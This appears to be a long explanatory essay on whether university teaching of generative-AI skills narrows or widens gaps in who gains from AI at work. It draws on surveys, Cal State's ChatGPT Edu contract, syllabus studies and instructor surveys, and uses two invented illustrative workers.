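# How universities spread AI skills, and who gains

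## How people learn to use AI for work, and how a gap is measured

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that produces text, code, images or other content on request. People mainly learn to use it for work at university, from an employer, or by themselves. Researchers disagree about which route matters most, and about whether university teaching narrows or widens the gap in who benefits from AI at work.

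Hannah and Carl are invented examples. Hannah is 22, has a new business degree from a mid-ranking public university, and has just started a job drafting replies to complaints at an insurance company. Carl is 47, has no degree, and has scheduled deliveries for the same builders' merchant for nineteen years. His manager now wants a weekly report written with an AI tool. Although neither will ever train an AI model, both need to know what to ask for, what to leave out (such as a customer's bank details), and how to notice when a fluent answer is wrong.

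### Using AI and building AI

Hannah and Carl need AI-use skills, meaning the ability to get useful, checked work out of AI tools. Building AI systems takes different skills, mainly programming and model development. *AI and skills*, an OECD brief, puts the share of workers who need these advanced skills below 1%, yet most AI training is aimed at future AI professionals. For *Bridging the AI skills gap*, the OECD searched course catalogues in Australia, Germany, Singapore and the United States and found that between 0.3% and 5.5% of courses had any AI content, most of them designed for that group.

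The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) made the same distinction in voluntary guidance it issued that February. *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* places managing and building AI beyond the baseline, which has five parts: understanding roughly how the tools produce their answers, knowing what they are good for, directing them, evaluating their output, and using them responsibly. Directing a tool means giving it context, relevant data and a purpose, then revising the request if the answer is unsatisfactory. Evaluating means checking facts against a trusted source and spotting what is missing.

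Evaluating AI output depends on knowledge that has nothing to do with AI. Carl knows which building sites refuse lorries before nine, so he will catch a bad delivery schedule that Hannah would miss, though she may well be better at writing the request.

### The three channels

A channel here means a way people learn to use AI. The OECD's *Where, what and how are adults learning?* sorts learning into three categories that loosely match the three channels. Formal learning is accredited and lasts at least a semester. Non-formal learning is organised but shorter or unaccredited, like a workshop. Informal learning is what people pick up by doing a job or watching a colleague.

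Learning to use AI at university is part of formal education, which most people finish before they start work. In a given year, only 8% of adults aged 25 to 65 in OECD countries take part in any formal education. Students, their families and taxpayers share the cost in proportions that vary by country. According to the OECD's *Educational attainment at an all-time high* (2025), 48% of young adults now complete tertiary education, up from 27% in 2000. In 2023, 26% of young adults from less-educated families had a tertiary qualification, compared with 70% of those from highly educated families.

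In *Beyond Tool Adoption*, Liu and Levy (2026) describe five stages through which university teaching might move students. The first two are non-use and uncritical use, which means handing in whatever the tool produced. At the third stage, informed use, students verify sources and know when not to rely on the tool. At the fourth, critical evaluation, they also judge whether the evidence and assumptions suit the discipline, and at the fifth they improve AI systems or workflows. Liu and Levy want every graduate to reach at least informed use, and most degree programmes to aim for critical evaluation. Students have time to practise these skills within a subject over a semester, but mostly not in a one-day workshop.

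The employer channel covers everything a firm does to get its staff using AI, including running courses, supplying tools, and simply telling people to use it (employer encouragement). It can reach workers at any point in their careers, but only while they are employed. According to the OECD's *Why is participation not more common?*, 65% of adults in non-formal job-related training had at least some of the cost covered by their employer, and 74% of such training took place in paid hours. The training is usually short, with about 42% of non-formal learning activities lasting a day or less and another 40% lasting up to a week. Its content is narrower than a university's and closer to the job.

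Employers also train some people much more than others. The OECD's *Who is missing out?* reports that 58% of the highest-earning quarter of workers took part in adult learning, compared with 34% of the lowest-earning quarter. Participation was 35 percentage points higher among adults with a tertiary degree than among those who never finished upper secondary school. It was 51% among those aged 25 to 34 and 26% among those aged 55 to 65. On all these measures, Hannah is more likely than Carl to get the next course. The figures come from a survey conducted in 2022 and 2023 and cover job training of every kind, so they describe the system that now has to deliver AI training, not AI training itself.

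People of any age can teach themselves to use AI, which takes time and perhaps a paid subscription. In a survey by the American non-profit JFF (2026), 62% of those who wanted to become more familiar with AI tools planned to experiment on their own and 53% to watch YouTube tutorials or take informal courses, while 16% planned to take a paid college or university course. What people learn on their own depends on what they happen to try and what their colleagues will share. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of knowledge workers, found that people who conceal their AI use at work deprive their colleagues of the chance to learn from it.

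The three channels are hard to separate. If a colleague shows Carl a trick at lunch, that counts as self-teaching, but if the same colleague shows him in a session the firm arranged, it counts under the employer channel. Hannah may have taught herself at 19, taken a university module at 21 and attended an induction at the insurance company she joined at 22. If she is later found to be good with AI, it will be hard to tell which of the three was responsible.

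### The arithmetic of a gap

"Who gains from AI" runs together several quantities that can move in opposite directions. For people who have jobs, a group's average pay effect is a product of three terms:

average pay effect = share who use AI at work × gain per user × share of that gain that reaches pay

The adoption gap is the difference between two groups in the share who use AI. American graduates, for instance, are more than twice as likely as non-graduates to have used AI at work. The gain per user is how much AI raises the output or quality of a user's work, measured here as a percentage of what that person produced before. The pass-through is the fraction of the extra value that goes to wages.

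In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. They asked these users how much time it had saved them in the past week. Counting non-users as saving nothing, the average saving across all workers was 2.3% of working time, or a little over 5% per user (2.3 / 0.43). Time saved is only a proxy for output, since people can use the extra time however they like.

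Gains from AI vary widely between users and can be negative. Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports that 19% of users in the New York Fed's November 2025 survey were still learning and found that tasks took them longer. Several experiments have found a levelling effect, in which weaker performers gain more than stronger ones on a given task. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews these experiments and offers the plausible explanation that levelling appears where the tool supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or where its output is reliably good. For example, an assistant for customer support staff was trained on the conversations of the most successful agents and passed their methods on to novices. Gains diverged or turned into losses where users had to judge for themselves which advice to accept, as a group of Kenyan entrepreneurs did.

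The best evidence so far on whether productivity gains from AI raise pay comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no effect of chatbot use on earnings two years after ChatGPT's launch, even among workers who reported substantial productivity gains. They list several possible reasons. The effect on pay may depend on whether the worker or the firm drove the adoption. Chatbots may draw people away from more valuable tasks, workers may take the benefit as a more pleasant job, and the way a country sets wages may leave little room for individual raises.

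This example, with invented numbers, shows why it is useful to distinguish the terms. Suppose employers tell all their staff to use AI, and also buy a specialised tool that only staff in the professional departments, who are mostly graduates, can use.

| | Share using AI | Gain per user | Share reaching pay | Average pay effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, before | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3.0% |
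| Non-graduates, before | 20% | 10% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Graduates, after | 60% | 15% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Non-graduates, after | 40% | 10% | 50% | 2.0% |

The adoption gap halves, from 40 percentage points to 20, but the gap in pay effects grows from 2 points to 2.5 because the specialised tool raised the gain per user only for graduates. Someone who looked only at adoption would conclude that employers had narrowed the gap, while someone who looked only at the gain per user would conclude that they had widened it and miss that non-graduates' pay effect had doubled.

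The answer also depends on which groups one compares. Suppose the gain is still 10% and the pass-through 50%, and that 70% of graduates from selective universities use AI, compared with 50% of graduates from less selective ones and 20% of non-graduates. Every university then introduces a compulsory course, and use among all graduates rises to 80%. The difference between institution tiers (universities grouped by selectivity or prestige) disappears. Carl has lost nothing, but he is now further behind graduates from both tiers, on average. The same course can therefore narrow the gap among graduates and widen the gap between graduates and non-graduates.

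The formula measures gains in percentages, so it doesn't show that the same percentage is worth more money to someone on a higher salary. It also leaves out whether people get hired. If AI lets Hannah's insurer answer complaints with fewer juniors, she might not be hired, even if her AI-use skills would raise her pay by 3%. AI might also lower the skill a job demands, which economists call simplification, and let Carl compete for work that used to require a degree. Humlum and Vestergaard found some evidence of this in Denmark, where chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often into IT support or clerical work, where formal credentials matter less. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few switched to noticeably change the average.

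### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys are the main source on who uses AI and how they learned. Their weak points are the sample and the wording of the questions. Bick and colleagues recruited about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries through a commercial online panel and weighted the answers to match each country's workforce on recorded traits. Weighting cannot correct for traits nobody recorded, such as a fondness for technology among people who join online panels. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* (2026) used a more expensive kind of panel, which recruits by postal address so that people cannot volunteer. Wording matters at least as much as the sample. In October 2025 the Pew Research Center put AI use on the job at roughly one in five US workers. A month later, too soon for use to have doubled, the New York Fed got 39% by counting anyone who had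 used it in the past twelve months.

Surveys are poor evidence of cause. The OECD estimates that adults who take part in training earn 17% more than those who don't, but only 7% more after adjusting for factors such as education, age and occupation. Even that 7% may reflect the motivation of people who sign up rather than the effect of the training.

A randomised experiment deals with this problem by assigning people to AI or to a course at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. The results show cause and effect, but only for the setting studied. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates randomly given access to AI learned more, and a smaller advantage remained after a week. But students in the laboratory had little else to do with their time. In ordinary study many would use AI to finish sooner, and the effect on learning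 could go either way. The benefits can also be uneven. In Anand and Idan's *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject with or without AI. The AI group did better on average, but most of the gain went to the participants most capable with AI, while the least capable gained little or even did worse. Experiments also become outdated quickly, because a task that AI tools could not do in 2023 may be routine for them in 2026.

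A correspondence study is an experiment in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ in one feature, such as a line about a university course in generative AI, and compare how many replies each version gets. This isolates how employers respond to that line. It cannot measure whether the skill makes anyone better at the job, and it usually ends before employers and applicants discuss salary.

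When researchers can't run a lottery, they compare firms or workers before and after some of them adopt AI. If adopters' pay rises by 5% and that of similar non-adopters by 4%, the estimated effect is one percentage point. Humlum and Vestergaard used this method with survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers in 7,000 workplaces, linked to official pay records, and could rule out average effects on earnings above 2%. The method assumes that both groups' pay would have grown at the same rate if neither had adopted AI. It also can't detect changes that affect both groups equally, such as a general fall in the wage for drafting letters. Their records stop in December 2024, which is a long time ago for a technology that changes this quickly.

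Some questions are too large for any of these designs, such as how the graduate wage premium (how much more graduates earn than people without a degree) would change if every university taught AI-use skills. To study them, economists build a calibrated model, which is a set of equations describing the economy, with values chosen so that the model reproduces known facts. They then change one thing in the model and compute the consequences. The model can include effects on people who never took the course, but its results depend on its assumptions, and two models that fit the same past data can give different predictions.

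Hardly any study compares the three channels with each other. Most compare people who used one channel with people who did not, and some have no comparison group at all. Liu and Levy taught more than 330 people at North Carolina State University and saw behaviour consistent with progress, but they acknowledge that they had no comparison group and no validated test before and after. Most judgements about which channel does more therefore rest on combining studies of different people, tools and outcomes.

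### Four positions

Some argue that universities narrow the gap, because students already use AI, often without guidance. *Bridging the Skills Gap* (2025) argues that these students need their universities to show them how to use it well. Others argue that universities widen the gap, because degrees go disproportionately to people who were already ahead, and teaching AI skills there adds to their lead. A third view is that employers matter more than universities. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* supports this with its finding that encouragement and tools at work predict who uses AI far better than formal AI training does. A fourth view is that people can teach themselves, because the tools are cheap and respond to plain language, and people learn them more through practice than instruction.

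## The case that universities narrow the gap

People who are confident with technology, or whose friends already use it, tend to pick up new tools first. Others wait until someone shows them, and some never start. Supporters of university teaching argue that universities can change this because they can reach all their students at once. If a university buys a licence for the whole campus, or puts AI into a compulsory first-year course, a student who would never have signed up for a workshop gets the same start as a classmate who has used ChatGPT since school.

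When a compulsory course brings everyone to about the same level, as in the earlier example, the group that was furthest behind gains the most, whatever the reason it was behind. A voluntary course may not narrow the gap, because the people who sign up may be mostly those who were already ahead.

### From a licence to a skill

The fuller version of the argument has four steps, since students don't learn to use AI just by being given a licence: free access, permission, instruction, and practice on assessed work. Free access saves students the cost of a subscription, typically about $20 a month. Permission removes the fear of being accused of cheating. Instruction covers what students may not learn by trial and error, such as how to check an answer or which data to keep out of a request. Practice on assessed work gives them a reason to take care, because it counts towards a grade and a teacher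 who knows the subject sees the result. For example, Hannah's business degree might have had her use AI to answer invented customer complaints, with marks for the replies and for every error she caught in the drafts.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, studied a college that had taken few of these steps. Between December 2024 and February 2025 they surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont with some 2,800 undergraduates. Middlebury had no college-wide AI policy and left the rules to departments and teachers. Of the 634 students who answered the questions on AI, 83% were using it that semester, after weighting to match the college's mix of subjects. Only 9% had started using it for academic work before spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release.

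AI use differed most between fields of study. About 87% of natural science students used AI, compared with 60% in languages and 54% in literature. Men's usage rate was about 10 percentage points higher than women's. The gap had been almost 9 points before spring 2023, so two years of rapid adoption had not closed it.

Other results fit the argument less well. Students with below-median first-year grades were more likely than the rest to use AI at least a few times a month (69% against 54%), and Black and Asian students used it more than white students did. So at Middlebury, the students who used AI less were not generally the disadvantaged ones. Literature students may also have found AI less useful for their work. If so, a compulsory course would raise their use but might not help them much.

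Cost did not keep many Middlebury students from using AI. Among those who used it, 88% used the free version of ChatGPT and only 11% paid for any AI service. Free access to better tools could still matter, because willingness or ability to pay differs between schools. In a 2024 survey at Harvard, the share paying was 30%. But Middlebury already gave all its students free access to Microsoft Copilot, and only 10% of them knew about it.

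Some 19% of students also found their courses' AI policies unclear, and only 31% said they knew how to cite AI properly. Contractor and Reyes asked students how likely they would be to use AI under four class policies. With unrestricted use, 53% said they were likely or extremely likely to use it. The figure was 42% with no explicit policy, about the same when the teacher required them to cite AI, and 13% under a ban. Going by these answers, about a fifth of the students who would use AI if it were explicitly unrestricted would not use it if a teacher had no objection but never mentioned it. Each student rated all four policies together, though, which may have exaggerated the differences.

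Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson avoided that problem in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (2024), a survey experiment with students in Norway, by showing each student only one policy, chosen at random. Contractor and Reyes report that a ban lowered intended use by 37 percentage points among women and 21 among men. The ban therefore shifted the gap between men and women by about 16 points in men's favour, and lifting it would reverse that shift. This is early evidence, from a time when far fewer students used AI, and it covers only what they said they would do in an imagined course. Still, men at Middlebury were also substantially more likely than women to say they would use AI despite a ban. If students do behave this way, bans in some of a university's courses mostly hold back the students who obey them, and clearly permitting AI is an easy way to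 help women catch up.

### Cal State's licence for half a million people

The best-documented attempt to reach many people is at the California State University system (Cal State), which has more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff. In January 2025 it signed a contract with OpenAI for ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities with higher usage limits and stronger data protection. OpenAI faced no competing bids, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). Cal State's chancellor, Mildred García, said that no other university system in the world was doing anything on this scale.

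The original contract cost $17 million for 18 months. In May 2026 Cal State renewed it for three years at $13 million a year, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* (2026). The new price is about $24 a year for each person covered, little more than an individual pays for one month of a typical subscription. It looks less remarkable when divided among only the people who activated their accounts. The Orion, a student newspaper at Chico State, reported just over 140,000 activated accounts in September 2025, or roughly 27% of those eligible. A year later, Torres (2026), in *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract*, gave the share as about 47%. At that share, the annual cost is around $52 per activated account. Some of those accounts may have gone unused since.

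In autumn 2025 California State University surveyed its students and staff about AI and received 94,060 replies, 80,626 of them from students. The university's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026) reports that regular AI use varied by no more than five percentage points between racial and ethnic groups. First-generation students, whose parents did not complete a degree, used AI at nearly the same rate as other students.

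Supporters of campus licences hope for this kind of equality, but the licence probably did little to produce it. Only about a quarter of the students said they got AI tools through their institution, while 84% used ChatGPT, so most of them must have been using their own accounts. A single survey also cannot show whether the groups were further apart before the licence began. The roughly 17% of students who replied may differ from those who did not.

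If students from different backgrounds already use AI about equally often, the university's remaining task is to equalise how well they use it. That takes instruction, and Cal State has delivered much less of it. Its training was voluntary, and by April 2026 only 0.7% of students (about 3,300) and 16% of faculty had completed it, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026). In the survey, 67% of students disagreed that their professors taught them to use AI effectively, although 69% of faculty said they gave students specific guidance on how to do so. Both could be true if much of the guidance is a paragraph in a syllabus, or if students answered about most of their professors rather than the one who helped.

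First-generation students were the most interested in formal AI training, with 53% wanting it, compared with 45% of other students. This supports the case for universities, since students with nobody at home to ask have more use for a teacher. But although half of all students said they wanted training, fewer than one in a hundred finished the course on offer, which suggests that AI teaching has to be part of ordinary courses to reach most students.

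Permission to use AI also varied between classes. Of the faculty who replied, 18% forbade AI in their classes, 22% discouraged it, 19% encouraged it and 6% required it. Torres describes a mechanical engineering student whose thermal systems professor heavily encouraged AI while his ethics professor threatened serious consequences for anyone caught using it. The Cal State Student Association concluded that "access alone is not equity". Its *CSU Students’ Response to the CSU AI Initiative* (2026) reports that many students did not know they had ChatGPT Edu, and that some preferred the free version because they feared the university could monitor what they typed into the licensed one.

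Some Cal State teachers do build AI into assessed work. Aaron DeRosa, who teaches English at Cal Poly Pomona, lets students use AI if they disclose it, share their prompts and verify the answers. For DeRosa, having ChatGPT write the sentences would defeat the purpose of an assignment that tests sentence construction, but AI can help with other parts of the writing when the assignment tests ideas. Linchi Kwok, who teaches hospitality at the same university, has students produce AI content and then analyse it. Such teaching is close to what supporters have in mind, but whether students get it depends on their teacher.

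The contract remains in force and unpopular with many of the people it covers. Hyson (2026), in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*, reported a protest at San Diego State University that October. Faculty opponents say general-purpose chatbots suit a university poorly because their answers are unreliable, and that the spending is hard to justify while Cal State faces $144 million in budget cuts. Two Chico State professors, Nik Janos and Zach Justus, replied that without the contract some students would have only the limited free version, and everyone's data would be less secure.

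When it renewed the licence, Cal State promised more training and clearer guidance, though a spokesperson had no details to give. A bill introduced in the state assembly in February 2026 would require Cal State to provide training on any AI product it deploys on campus. So far Cal State has published figures on activations, use and opinions, but none that show whether its graduates do better work with AI, or get better jobs, than they would have without the licence.

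The University of California has now bought ChatGPT Edu for all its students and faculty, according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026). The agreement began on December 1, 2026, runs for a year and costs $1.2 million, less than a tenth of Cal State's annual bill. The university says that students have uneven access to AI, and that a licence gives them more equal opportunities whether or not they can afford to pay. Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026) reports that the terms include workshops for employees, lessons for researchers on checking AI's work, and help from OpenAI and campus career centres with using AI in job applications. Each teacher still decides whether students use AI in their courses. The scheme relies on faculty to do the teaching, but faculty leaders complained that they learned of the decision only an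 hour before the public did.

### Reaching people who are not on campus

None of this helps Carl, who is not a student. But universities can also teach people outside their degree programmes. In 2018, years before ChatGPT, the University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor launched Elements of AI, a free online course that required no programming and aimed to teach the basics to 1% of Finns. It later spread to many other countries and attracted more than a million sign-ups. Anyone with an internet connection can take it, so it avoids the main weakness of a campus licence. But people still have to sign up, and those who do may not finish. The course also focuses on explaining what AI is, including machine learning and neural networks. Carl would better understand why a chatbot makes things up, but he wouldn't get any practice at using one to produce a usable weekly report.

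Since 2020 the British government has funded much more intensive training through master's-level conversion courses in AI and data science for graduates of other subjects. It also funds £10,000 scholarships aimed at under-represented groups, including women, Black students and disabled students. The scholarships help with the fees and lost earnings that make a year's study expensive. They can narrow gaps among graduates, particularly in who gets to build AI systems, because the courses mostly teach students to build them. Carl could not normally enrol because he has no first degree. The programme's headline figures count places and scholarships but don't measure what students did at work afterwards.

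In the United States, the Workforce Pell grant looks more promising for people like him. Pell grants are federal aid for students on low incomes. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed in July 2025, extended them from July 2026 to short job training courses that last 8 to 15 weeks and take at least 150 hours. A state's governor must approve each programme as preparation for a high-skill, high-wage or in-demand occupation. At least 70% of students must complete the programme and, unusually for public funding, at least 70% must find work.

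These conditions exclude most courses in using AI. A ten-hour introduction is far too short, and using AI well is part of many jobs rather than an occupation in itself. A programme must also have run for at least a year before it qualifies, by which time an AI course may be out of date. AI training is more likely to qualify as part of another programme, such as a certificate in bookkeeping or logistics. Carl would have to qualify on income and find 150 hours for a course mostly about a job he has done for nineteen years.

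Shorter credentials could meet some of this need. According to San Diego State University's *News & Press Coverage*, California's labour agency has launched AI-Ready California, a pilot programme meant to offer basic AI education across the state through a micro-credential (a certificate for a short course). The programme is aimed at the right people, but its launch alone doesn't show that they will enrol.

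### Whether buying licences creates capability

Universities UK, the main representative body for British universities, has made this case its official position. Its *Future Jobs Roadmap* (2026) says employers want graduates who can apply critical thinking to AI. The share of students whose university provides AI tools has risen from 9% to 38% in two years, and Universities UK sees a risk of a gap between students who can get the latest tools and those who cannot. It wants affordable deals negotiated for the whole sector to give every undergraduate access, so that no student misses out because of cost. It also wants every course to have an "AI trailblazer" on its teaching staff to make sure students learn what the tools can and cannot do in their subject.

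Carrigan (2026), in *Buying enterprise AI is not a magic wand*, calls the Roadmap reasonable in its own terms but doubts that cost prevents any students from trying up-to-date AI. Carrigan sees a subtler inequality between students who pay for unrestricted use of the best models and the many who rely on free versions. Removing it would mean buying everyone unrestricted use, which could overwhelm universities' IT budgets if prices rise. Carrigan's larger objection is that the Roadmap omits the "complex pedagogical steps" between having a tool and using it well. Those steps need time and investment, and buying licences may draw money and attention away from them. It is also unclear what one trailblazer per course would do.

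The California and Middlebury figures mostly support Carrigan on this. Most Middlebury students used AI though few paid for it, and Cal State's licence reached far more people than its training did. But the Roadmap asks for teaching as well as tools, and universities can negotiate prices that students cannot. The disagreement is largely about what a university will do after buying licences, and Cal State's first 18 months are not encouraging.

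A small American study offers some support for the idea that the same teaching can bring students from different institutions to a similar level. *Knowing how to use AI tools is not the same* (Pham, 2026) describes a series of workshops that brought together undergraduates from the City University of New York, a large public system, and graduate engineering students from New York University, a private one. People from industry showed how they used AI in their jobs, and the students practised on workplace tasks and explained their decisions. The two groups reached similar levels of applied use. Attendance mattered more, with 21% of those who came to one or two workshops creating something with AI, compared with 56% of those who came to six or more.

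Pham, who founded the programme, calls the study preliminary and complains that colleges too often declare such programmes successful before anyone knows whether students use what they learned. The study was small, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the two groups, and students who turn up to six workshops were probably keener to begin with.

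## The case that universities widen the gap

The New York workshops taught students from a public university and a private one together, which ordinary university teaching rarely does. Most adults get no university teaching about AI, and what students learn depends on where they enrolled, what they study and who teaches them. Those who think universities widen the gap argue that each of these differences favours people already ahead.

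### Teaching people who already have a lead

Universities could widen the gap even if they all taught AI equally well. According to the OECD, 70% of young adults from highly educated families get a tertiary qualification, compared with 26% of those from less-educated families. If learning to use AI at university raised every graduate's pay by 2%, the average gain would be 1.4% across the first group and 0.5% across the second, widening the gap between them by about 0.9 percentage points.

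Graduates also use AI more at work than non-graduates do, and they get more training from their employers. Hannah already has both advantages over Carl, and a university module in AI adds to them.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it applies to everything universities teach that raises pay, from accounting to nursing. The argument is about who goes to university, and it weakens as more people go. It also assumes that AI teaching raises graduates' pay and nobody else's. Chatbot use had no effect on pay in Denmark up to the end of 2024, and if AI skills have no effect either, teaching them can't widen a pay gap. If Hannah shows her colleagues what she learned, some of the benefit will go to people without degrees.

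### How quickly universities teach new knowledge

Students who do get to university may find that some institutions are slower than others to teach new material. Biasi and Ma (2022), in *The Education-Innovation Gap*, measured this by comparing course syllabi with published research. They used 1.7 million syllabi from 767 four-year American institutions, dating from 1998 to 2018, and 20 million articles from leading journals.

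For every syllabus and article, they counted how often each term from a long list of academic keywords appeared. They gave more weight to terms that were rare in earlier documents, because "CRISPR", a gene-editing method, reveals more about a biology course than "animals" does. From the weighted counts they calculated how similar each syllabus was to each article, on a scale from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). They then averaged the scores for older and for recent articles and took the ratio:

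education-innovation gap = 100 × (average similarity to older articles / average similarity to recent articles)

Recent articles typically came out about two years before the course and older ones about 16 years before, but Biasi and Ma adjusted these dates to the pace of each field, so "older" meant 12 years in medicine and 36 in religion. A higher ratio means a more dated course. For example, a computer science course taught in 2020 would have a higher ratio if it used Visual Basic, a language from 1991, than if it used Julia, a much newer one. Using a ratio cancels out differences in length and writing style. The weighting also means that classic topics covered by most courses in the field don't raise a course's ratio much.

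Courses differed so much that a teacher would have to replace about 70% of a syllabus to move it from the 75th percentile of the gap to the 25th. In an earlier version of the paper, Biasi and Ma reported that more selective and better-funded universities, and those with more advantaged students, taught newer material. In the May 2023 revision, they considered all the characteristics together, and the links with spending and admission test scores disappeared. The links with parental income and how much the faculty publish remained.

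Even with this revision, students at selective universities still get newer material on average, even if the reason is who teaches there rather than selectivity itself. The more serious problem for the argument is that the differences between universities are small. Biasi and Ma compared universities whose median parental incomes were one standard deviation (the typical spread around an average) apart, or about $31,000. The gap was only 0.2 points lower in the richer university's courses. They equate this difference with updating 10% of a typical syllabus, but it is just 3% of the gap's standard deviation across all courses.

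Differences between instructors account for 25% to 36% of the variation in the gap, compared with 2% to 4% for differences between universities. When a new instructor took over a course, the gap immediately fell by about as much as it differed between richer and poorer universities. Instructors who taught the same course for years mostly left the course unchanged. If AI teaching spreads the same way, two students at one university could easily have more unequal experiences than the average students of two different universities.

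In a follow-up study, *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success*, Biasi and Ma (2025) tested whether newer material helps students. They linked syllabi from seven public universities in Texas to the records of about 508,000 students. When registering, students could see only the previous term's syllabus, so they could not choose a course for updates made since then. This let Biasi and Ma separate the effect of newer material from the effect of which students seek it out. Courses one standard deviation closer to current research, equivalent to replacing about 63% of a typical syllabus, raised earnings by about 3% in the first three years after graduation and 7% in the next three.

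Newer course material raised graduate school attendance more for poorer students, by 3.4 percentage points among those with family incomes below $20,000 and 1.3 points among those above $80,000. But it raised earnings four to six years after graduation more for the richer group, by 13% compared with 7% for the poorer one, with no clear effect for families in between. It also made students with the lowest test scores slightly less likely to graduate. Biasi and Ma infer that students need other resources to turn new knowledge into higher pay. The earnings result is the most worrying part of the case that universities widen the gap, because it suggests that even identical courses could benefit richer students more.

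None of this work measures teaching about generative AI. The national syllabi stop in 2018 and the Texas ones in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Keeping up with current research is also different from teaching people to use a tool. A professor who publishes on machine learning may forbid chatbots in class, while a part-time lecturer who works in insurance could show Hannah how to check a drafted reply. Many students also started using chatbots before their teachers did, whereas new knowledge often reaches students through the researchers who teach them.

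Resources probably matter more for teaching people to build AI than for teaching them to use it. For *Bangladesh's AI Readiness*, Sultana, Samad and colleagues (2026) examined 35 computing and related programmes in Bangladesh and interviewed 59 students, teachers and industry professionals. They found outdated curricula, few chances for staff to train, and too little computing power. Students can practise using a chatbot on an ordinary phone, so a shortage of powerful computers should hinder them less in learning to use AI, though a shortage of trained teachers would still be a problem.

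### What American instructors teach about AI

More direct evidence comes from Ithaka S+R's *AI Skills for College Graduates* (2026). Ithaka S+R, a non-profit research organisation, invited 28,200 instructors at four-year American institutions to take a survey in April 2026, and closed it within two weeks, when it reached its target of 500 responses. The instructors rated how important 26 AI skills were for their graduates and said which ones they taught. The list came from HiBob, a human resources software company that had asked 200 American employers about the same skills.

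Instructors gave their highest ratings to using AI responsibly, keeping a person accountable for decisions, disclosing AI use, checking its output, and recognising when a subject is beyond one's expertise. Employers cared more about redesigning workflows, automating tasks and getting people and AI to work together efficiently. On average, the two groups agreed on the importance of only one skill, which was setting realistic expectations about what AI can speed up and what still takes human time.

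Instructors mostly taught what they valued. Two-thirds taught students to disclose and attribute AI use, and roughly half taught responsible use, checking output and human accountability. Only three of the 26 skills were taught by at least half of the instructors, and far fewer taught anything about workflows or automation.

Hannah's degree would therefore have been more likely to teach her to check an AI-drafted reply than to decide which complaints AI should draft replies to and who should approve them. She might learn to make those decisions on the job, but students with good internships, or parents who work in offices that use AI, could learn earlier. If so, the skills that universities leave out would also widen the gap, though the survey did not ask students where they learned their skills. Employers' ratings also do not prove that instructors have the wrong priorities, because a graduate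 who automates a task without being able to spot errors in the results may do more harm than good.

Instructors also doubted that their institutions had a plan. On average, they disagreed that their institution had a consensus on what AI skills are, and strongly disagreed that it had a shared way to assess them. One wrote that their institution had "announced AI literacy as a top priority" and done nothing since. Without a common plan, students depend on what individual teachers choose to do, much as they did in the syllabus data.

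The survey can't show whether AI teaching is better at more prestigious universities. Ithaka S+R published no results by institution or discipline and did not survey community colleges, the two-year colleges where many Americans start higher education. About 60% of the respondents taught at universities that award doctorates. Results by discipline would not have helped much, because the sample included only 27 computer scientists and 33 teachers of English literature. If half of the 27 computer scientists taught a skill, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way, even with a random sample.

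The true share of instructors who teach these skills is probably lower than the survey suggests, because the sample was not random. Fewer than 2% of those invited took part, and closing the survey early favoured people who answered quickly, who may have been more interested in AI. Several instructors wrote back that they objected to AI and would not participate. The gap between what employers want and what students learn may therefore be larger.

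### Differences between fields

Students at the same university can also get very different AI teaching depending on their subject. Zhang, Si and colleagues (2025) studied this at Nanjing University, one of China's leading universities, in *Mapping the AI Divide in Undergraduate Education*. In 2023 Nanjing began reforming its AI curriculum, with courses ranging from general ones for undergraduates to specialised ones on AI technology. If differences between fields persist there, they are likely to persist at universities that have done less.

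Zhang and colleagues mapped the university's departments as a network, linking those that shared courses, and used an algorithm to sort them into four groups: a core of science and engineering departments that shared many courses, a second group of sciences such as chemistry and medicine, a mix of social science and science, and a humanities and social science group that shared few courses with the rest. They then surveyed 301 students between March and May 2025. Students in the core group rated their ability to use and evaluate AI highest, and those in the humanities and social science group rated theirs lowest.

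The size of the difference is uncertain. The published averages for using AI are 4.05 in the core sciences and 3.25 in the humanities group, but the AI literacy scores exactly match those for two measures of motivation, presumably because one set was copied by mistake. A separate regression on the same students also shows ability falling from the sciences to the humanities, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

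Even the direction of the difference may have little to do with teaching. The students rated themselves, and science students may be more confident with technology, or may have chosen science because they liked technology. Students who entered in 2021 rated themselves higher than those who entered in 2024, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to more years of courses. But the 2021 entrants had also had more time to practise on their own, and only 25 respondents were from the 2024 intake. At Middlebury, which had no college-wide AI policy, use still differed between subjects, so such gaps can arise without organised teaching.

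Because universities offer different mixes of subjects, differences between fields could become differences between universities. Cao (2025), in *Essays on Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Labor Market Outcomes*, studied which majors expanded at American four-year colleges between 1990 and 2019. To identify the majors most closely related to AI, Cao searched their official descriptions for phrases such as "machine learning" and "robotics". The number of degrees in these majors grew about 53 percentage points more per decade than the number in majors unrelated to AI, though the estimate is imprecise.

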